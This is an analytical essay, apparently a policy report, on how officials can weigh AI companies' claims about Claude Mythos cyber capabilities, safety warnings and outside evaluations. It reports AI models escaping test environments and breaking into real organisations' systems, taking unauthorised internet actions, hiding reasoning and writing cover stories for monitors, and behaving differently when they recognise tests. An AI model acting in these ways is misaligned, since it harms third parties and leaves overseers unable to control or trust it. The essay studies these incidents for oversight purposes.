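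The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* reports another attempt to reproduce the OpenBSD discovery, by a group called Vidoc using larger public models. Opus 4.6 succeeded three times out of three and GPT-5.4 failed every time. Opus's success is better evidence that an existing model could have found the flaw, though anyone repeating a discovery has the advantage of knowing there is something to find.

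### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview directly. The institute sells no AI products, although it depends on companies for early access to their models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level security puzzles. No model could complete any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

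The institute also had models attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment.

These networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The institute gave the model access to them at the start, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

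According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Claude Mythos, tested in May, completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six on the company network, but no earlier model had completed the industrial simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

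Part of the public argument arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. People who said that GPT-5.5 was about as good were often comparing it with the early version, and on the company network they were right. But Anthropic's partners had received the later version, so the first outside test was of a weaker model than the one in use. The opposite happened with OpenAI's o3, whose headline score came from a more powerful setup than customers could buy.

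Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten the institute's earlier trend, but its shorter tasks had become too easy to measure by how much. Mythos Preview completed the six longest of these tasks every time, even with a tight limit on its computing.

### Firefox

In April Mozilla announced that the latest version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier had agreed with the sceptics that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) he called the new total "an extraordinary number".

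Mozilla's official list of vulnerabilities credited only three to Claude, so SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* suggested that many of the 271 were probably minor. This guess was reasonable but wrong. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the organisation puts the flaws its own teams find into a few group listings, three of which covered 316 bugs in that version of Firefox. The three flaws credited to Claude were not among the 271, because Anthropic had reported them separately a couple of months earlier.

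Mozilla gives a flaw a high rating when it causes certain kinds of crash, and generally does not build an attack to find out whether one is possible. A high rating therefore does not mean that an attacker could have taken over somebody's computer. Firefox also has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws. Mozilla's engineers saw the model try repeatedly to get around one of these defences and fail.

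The number of fixes is good evidence that the model was useful, partly because a browser maker gains little by announcing that its product had hundreds of flaws. But the jump from 22 to 271 overstates the improvement from one model to the next. After the first Opus 4.6 results, Mozilla's engineers built a system that had many copies of a model search different files and test whether the flaws they suspected were real. The engineers used it first with Opus 4.6, which also found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, and then switched to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits both better models and improvements in its own methods.

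Mozilla's monthly totals fit this explanation. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The total was already rising before Mozilla released the version with the 271 fixes, but it rose far more in April.

### curl

The most disappointing result for Anthropic came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that Mythos Preview produced five findings. The curl team confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability. The other four were three false alarms and an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing", in a post quoted by bubbles.town. He acknowledged that the model might be slightly better than earlier tools.

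Stenberg had nothing obvious to gain from this verdict, and he knows the code as well as anyone. But curl was an unusually hard test. His team had already examined it with several AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. If those fixes had removed most of the flaws that earlier tools could find, even a much better model would have had little left to report.

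This cannot be the whole explanation, though. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Unless nearly all of them were found before the Mythos scan or were in code added after it, the scan missed some.

Stenberg's November post also covers a second scan, in which a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses, so this may not be a test of Mythos. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

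Only 11 percent of the second scan's reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic's reviewers found 91 percent of serious reports to be real. The figures measure different things, because Anthropic's covers only flaws that the model rated high or critical, and the model rated 44 of the 45 curl flaws low. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A reader could truthfully cite either figure, but the two give very different impressions of how reliable Anthropic's reports are.

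### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The results are easier to reconcile if we separate finding a flaw from exploiting it, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) does. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a large advance in finding them.

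For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The best models scored close to the maximum on the benchmark that Newport had relied on, so it could not show a large difference between them, though newer and harder benchmarks could.

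Much of the model's lead came from four sources: the AI Security Institute's simulations, a benchmark that Anthropic created, and two others whose development it supported. Given the institute's results, the lead is probably real, but its exact size is less certain than the index suggests.

In the most direct comparison of the two models, Carlini and colleagues asked each to build attacks from the same Firefox flaws, which Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Newport cites the researcher Philo Groves, who objected that the test required certain security features to be switched off. His objection is a good reason not to assume the 181 attacks would work against real users, but it does not explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.6.

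The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations made public. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but the organisations were also searching much harder. Carlini and colleagues had searched OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000, or about $20 a search. At that price, the $100 million of free use that Anthropic offered would pay for about five million searches. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

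The partners could not settle the question either. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories and called it "a real step forward", but said a clean comparison with earlier models was difficult. Palo Alto Networks said it had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it credited advanced models in general. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against attacks. To measure the improvement, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget, and count the real flaws and false alarms from each.

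Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. This would still be valuable, because people have to check the reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had fixed 75.

### The original claim, part by part

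| What Anthropic said in April | Best evidence | Our verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model had found thousands of high-severity flaws | By 22 May reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 they checked, and over 4,000 more were waiting | Very probably true |
| These included some in every major operating system and browser | Mozilla confirmed hundreds in Firefox, and Anthropic gave examples from OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux | Partly confirmed |
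| AI could surpass all but the most skilled people | Mozilla compared it to elite researchers, but curl's developers were unimpressed | True for some software |
| The model was a leap in exploiting flaws | It was about seven months ahead of trend | True |
| The model was a leap in finding flaws | Firefox fixes rose from 22 to 271, with better methods as well as a better model | Unclear |
| Other developers would soon have similar abilities | By May GPT-5.5 had matched the early version on the simulated company network | Largely true |

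The first verdict depends partly on extrapolation. The model had reported 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source software by 22 May. If 62 percent of these are confirmed, the total will be nearly 3,900. Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand others in their own software, but the partners supplied those figures themselves and most of the details were still secret.

Newport's rule was a poor guide to what to believe, because it would have led readers to dismiss claims that were mostly true, but it was more useful for deciding what to ask for. Ordinary readers would have lost little by following it, since outside results arrived within weeks. Officials had less time, because some useful precautions had to be taken before attackers obtained similar tools.

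### How US officials responded

Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the Trump administration on the model. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve then called the heads of large banks to a private briefing, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

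The White House also invited Anthropic's chief executive to meet Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, according to The Observer's *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026). The administration had earlier called the company an "unacceptable" national security risk. The Observer also reported that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos. If so, at least one part of the government could judge the model from its own experience, without having to decide how far to trust Anthropic.

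A briefing for banks takes little effort, and the advice to update software and restrict access to it would have been sound even if Anthropic had exaggerated. Wrongly dismissing the claim would have done more harm than wrongly believing it, so even an official who thought it had only a one-in-five chance of being true could reasonably have held the briefing.

Officials then turned to controlling who could use the model. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary from May, criticises the White House for refusing to let more organisations use it and dismisses one explanation, a shortage of computing power, as an excuse. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations after several weeks of work with the government and others, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considered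 modestly better at security tasks. It also released a related model, Fable, to the public that month, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Within months, the government had gone from calling the company a security risk to using its model, and then to restricting its models.

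The withdrawal is weak evidence that Anthropic's claims were true. Officials may have acted because they believed the claims, but the administration also had a history of conflict with the company. Still, the withdrawal suggests that officials did not dismiss the models as marketing.

Withdrawing a model also requires much stronger evidence than briefing a bank does. Customers lost the use of the two models for 19 days, and some of them were presumably using the models to repair their own software. To decide whether the withdrawal was worthwhile, officials needed to know how much damage the models could do to well-defended systems, and how much of that damage attackers could already do with other models. The public tests from April and May had not answered the first question, and GPT-5.5's results gave officials good reason to ask the second.

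## Should warnings from AI companies be discounted too?

AI companies' general warnings about their products are weak evidence of danger, because a company could profit from them whether or not the danger was real. Their admissions of specific accidents are much stronger evidence, because a company would be unlikely to invent a break-in that got it subpoenaed. Boeing and SAIC gave no such warnings about Future Combat Systems (FCS), so that programme offers little guidance on whether to discount them.

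### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups.

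Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left that job. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes Sacks's argument that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. Sacks compared a regulator to the DMV, the offices where Americans get their driving licences. He said models would wait in long queues for approval, while Chinese developers would not have to wait.

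On this reading, a warning advertises a powerful product and also encourages rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both saying that their models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, suggests that the companies had motives for speaking out at that time, to make money from the share sales and to reach political goals before the midterm elections. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

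Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different complaint in the same report. She said talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as military AI systems that people already use to kill. She could be right even if the future danger is real.

### Anthropic's reply

A week after Sacks's first accusation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them work with Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic was the only frontier company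 to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control, and that this had cost it significant revenue.

The exemption seems to us his best argument. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would not normally help to write an exemption for them. Anthropic was also the only major AI developer to back SB 53, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). If the law had protected big developers from small ones, the other big developers would have had the same reason to support it. But Anthropic had had a published safety policy since 2023, so the law required little of it, and its support is not much evidence that it thinks AI is dangerous.

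His point about start-ups is weaker. Most start-ups that use Anthropic's models are only customers, and a law could burden the few that train competing models without affecting the rest. The restriction on Chinese sales cost money, but it is evidence of a concern about China, and it also denied the product to possible competitors.

404 Media, a technology news site, said Amodei's statement was clearly designed to calm investors. It may have been, but anyone can read the exemption in SB 53, so readers don't have to trust him on this part of the reply.

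In August 2026 Amodei went further and said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to Congress fits neither side's account very well. Most of its critics thought it too weak, which is hard to explain if Anthropic meant to burden its rivals with regulation, but is consistent with Anthropic wanting rules it could accept.

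A company may believe in the danger it warns about and also prefer rules that hurt its competitors. An official can therefore accept the warning and reject the bill the company supports.

### General warnings

A company's motives are hard to settle, so it helps to ask whether it would have given the same warning if the danger were not real. If the warning is a general one, it probably would have. Anthropic has presented itself as the more cautious company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. An article on the website The State of AI argues that existential risk has been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because such talk set its products apart from its rivals'.

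Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance of serious danger, and the company would be 95 percent likely to issue its warning if the danger were real and 80 percent likely if it were not. The warning should then raise the official's estimate only to about 23 percent.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This is a good answer to the charge that it invented the warnings to help sell its shares. But when a company gives the same warning every year, whatever its latest models can do, officials learn little about those models from it.

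The warnings may have hurt the company. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and worried that this was making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei disagreed and attributed the public's view mainly to a lack of trust. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that its position on safety could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

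Despite its warnings, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trades were 34 percent above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The price might have been higher without the warnings, but they evidently did not make the shares hard to sell.

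Anthropic also told investors in the filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) calls the list of risks perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. But companies have a legal reason to list anything that might later lead to a lawsuit, so Anthropic would probably have included this risk even if it had thought the risk was remote.

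The filing's tone is more informative than the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied stock analysts by comparing what they told different audiences, and the same method works here. If Anthropic's warnings were mainly meant to excite investors, we would expect the company to sound more alarmed when it addressed them, but it sounded less alarmed. It may have thought that the danger would put investors off. This doesn't rule out Sacks's theory that the warnings are aimed at the government.

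### Withholding a model and pausing training

Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market in April 2026. It would have had less reason to do so if the model were harmless, so the decision is better evidence of danger than a speech warning of it. But a company that could not afford to run a model for millions of customers might also withhold it and claim it was too dangerous to release. Outsiders can seldom see how much revenue a company has given up.

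Anthropic did not visibly suffer. It kept selling its other models, and a funding round in May valued it at $965 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, it had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up.

Withholding models may also become more profitable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people think the companies could keep their strongest models to themselves and let others benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. If that ever earns more than selling access to the models, a decision to withhold one will be very weak evidence that it is dangerous.

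After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI took the more costly step of pausing parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. A pause wastes expensive computing time and lets rivals catch up, so a company with no real problem would not want one. But two weeks is a modest sacrifice, and outsiders have trouble checking how much of the work stopped.

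Anthropic has also lost government business over its principles. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute makes it harder to believe that the company's talk of safety is only marketing, but it is not evidence about whether its models might escape human control.

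### Admitting to break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

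The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. In one case Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it.

Anthropic would almost certainly not have announced these break-ins unless they had happened. Suppose an official thought there was a 5 percent chance of such an incident at a given company. If a company would admit to a real incident half the time and invent one only once in a thousand times, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 500 and raises the official's estimate to about 96 percent. The admission is strong evidence even if companies are not especially frank, because so few would make a false confession.

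The incidents were also poor advertising. Anthropic said Claude got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's report of an escape through an unknown flaw was more flattering, but OpenAI was still admitting that its models had attacked another company.

Legal trouble followed the disclosures. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent both companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It wanted their marketing materials and documents about the incidents and their safeguards, and planned to make executives testify. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The European Commission can fine developers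 up to 3 percent of their global turnover, which would be almost $2 billion for Anthropic at its August revenue rate of about $65 billion a year.

This harm came partly from the incidents themselves, and Anthropic might have suffered more if it had hidden them and somebody had found out. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. But Anthropic's testing partner would have known, and an employee could have told a journalist. The disclosure is therefore much better evidence that the break-ins happened than that Anthropic is unusually honest. Officials will learn even less about companies' honesty from future disclosures, because in October the administration announced that AI companies must report such incidents immediately.

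An official should believe the admissions in these reports more readily than the reassurances. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly done what the company asked while under a false impression. Anthropic would have wanted to say this whether or not it was true. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

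By then Anthropic had counted four incidents, and it reported that a much larger search had found no others as serious. Claude did much of the checking, on 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Anthropic's claim to have found no others as serious deserves more of a discount than anything else in the reports, because it suits the company and depends on the company's own product.

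The evidence for at least one incident does not depend on a developer's claims. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

The break-ins show that developers can fail for months to notice what their models are doing, since the earliest one involving Anthropic's models dated from April. They are weaker evidence for the larger danger that the companies warn about, because Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own in the July cases, and the newest of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real.

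### What employees say

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

Coxon very probably would not have resigned in this way if he had thought the danger was slight. He lost his job, and probably any unvested shares, about ten weeks before Anthropic went public. We don't know how many shares he kept. If he kept some, he might have profited from warnings that made the technology sound powerful, but he also called for a pause in development, which no shareholder would expect to raise the share price. He gained a lot of attention, which could help his later career.

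His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. People who worry about AI are probably more likely than others to join Anthropic. Even if only one in a thousand employees is alarmed enough to leave, a company of 5,000 will have five such resignations.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone before the end of this decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His 10 percent is a forecast, and nobody can check it. The missing plan is better evidence, because he is one of the people most likely to know whether a plan exists, and its absence reflects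 badly on his own department. (It could also help the department get more money and staff.)

According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei then said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but also set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious. Amodei gave up much less by agreeing with Coxon than Coxon had by speaking.

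Mills's report for Axios in November suggests the worry was widespread. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

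The people who spoke to Axios were anonymous, so they risked less than Coxon did and would lose less if they were wrong. Some of them did not work at either company. Those who did had probably discussed the models with one another, so an official should not count the group as two dozen independent witnesses. Someone losing an argument at work may also talk to a reporter to put pressure on the other side.

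Still, employees with shares had a strong reason to keep quiet. Anthropic had gone public five days earlier at a price that depended partly on its selling better models, and they were warning that those models might not be safe to release. Some of their claims were also specific. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Anthropic gave this some support in its filing, where it reported that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

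We would give employees' accounts more weight than a chief executive's speech, especially when the employees describe what a model did rather than predict what AI will do to the world.

### The critics' own interests

Many of the people who dismiss the warnings also have something to gain. Sacks is a venture capitalist and Baker is an investor, and regulation could reduce the value of the companies that such investors own. Elon Musk, who publicly backed Sacks during the October 2025 dispute, ran a rival AI developer, xAI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, has quarreled publicly with Amodei (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Government officials also have an interest, because AI has driven much of the recent growth in the US economy.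 President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

Anthropic's defenders are no more neutral. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" during the 2025 dispute, is a partner at an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic.

Sacks's accusation deserves less weight for the same reason that Anthropic's general warnings do. He would probably have accused the company of fear-mongering even if the danger were real, because he objects to almost any new regulator for AI. An official who discounts Amodei's warning because he is an interested party has the same reason to discount Sacks's claim that there is nothing to fear.

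Sacks's argument about the rules is more useful than his argument about motives, because an official can check it against the text of a bill. The text will show which companies are exempt, what the others would have to do and how long a model would wait for approval.

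## What can a government do besides discount?

A government can check many claims instead of guessing how far to discount them, but different claims need different checks. A proof or demonstration can establish what a model has done, and outside testers can measure what an unreleased model does. The government can also write contracts that make a seller pay for a broken promise, and set markers in advance to spot a bad forecast early. When no check will give an answer in time, officials can still work out which precautions are worth taking.

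### Claims that carry their own proof

A buyer can ignore the seller's motives when outsiders can check the result. If a company publishes a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check it, and if the proof is written in Lean, a computer can. If a company reports a software flaw, an engineer can follow its instructions and see whether the program crashes.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

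When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems a year later, it supplied full Lean proofs for 42 percent of them, so outsiders could check those without taking the company's word. But Lean would not have caught the 2025 mistake, because the solutions GPT-5 found were already in the literature and would have passed the check if somebody had translated them into Lean. A proof checker like Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is new, that it is the one mathematicians cared about, or that a model found the proof without much help. Bloom caught the mistake because he knew the subject, and a government needs people like him even when a computer has checked every line.

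This kind of evidence can prove that a model has a capability, but not that the model is safe. One successful attack proves that a model can break into a certain system, but no number of failed attempts proves that it can't. A company can also show only its successes, so an official should ask how many times it tried.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because a company can't responsibly publish an attack on software that people still use. An agency can avoid this problem by building a copy of one of its own networks and watching the company's model try to break in. Because the agency chooses the target, the company can't pick an easy one.

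### Government testers

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. Two government bodies do much of this testing, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither started with the legal power to demand a model, so both have relied on agreements with developers. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

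The two bodies began with very different resources. The UK government gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American body in 2024.

Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to go easy on it, because the company could delay their access to its next model. We have seen no evidence that either body has softened a finding. The UK institute reported in August 2026 that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, which embarrassed both the institute and the company.

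Even good testers find it easier to show what a model can do than what it can't. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model's results were still improving at that limit, so it would probably have done better with more. It also failed the industrial simulation, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the test did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

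Unlike the Army's radios, AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) mentions earlier work in which Apollo and OpenAI found that models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behaviour. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse in use.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that better supporting software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A test result applies to one model with the software and budget the testers gave it, and an attacker may have better software or more money.

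### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests of a finished model cannot show how quickly a company's research is speeding up or what its models did during training. To find out, an outsider has to look inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access".

EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove certain categories of information, and Anthropic decides what falls within them.

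This last rule mattered in METR's November assessment, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

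Redaction need not be this heavy. METR ran an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The access also revealed something that discounting could not have. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

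Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the company was to a multiple of two. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is also a multiple of two, so the company had some reason to stress that it was still below that level. An official who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate their progress would have adjusted the statement in the wrong direction.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably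 disqualify an auditor with such ties. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have legal powers, but METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

METR can't make Anthropic do anything, as Gyges says, but an official deciding what to believe needs evaluators who will report bad news, and METR has reported some. Besides publicising the redactions, METR announced that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The social ties worry us more, since readers can't tell what a friendly evaluator chose not to look for. METR also acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices then would not have held up against a developer who tried to game them.

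OpenAI has offered its evaluators less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot the company announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. Another evaluator, Transluce, has six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

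*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. We think the rule about employees is the most damaging, because they are often the only people who know what a model did before outsiders had access to it.

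### Who chooses and pays the auditor

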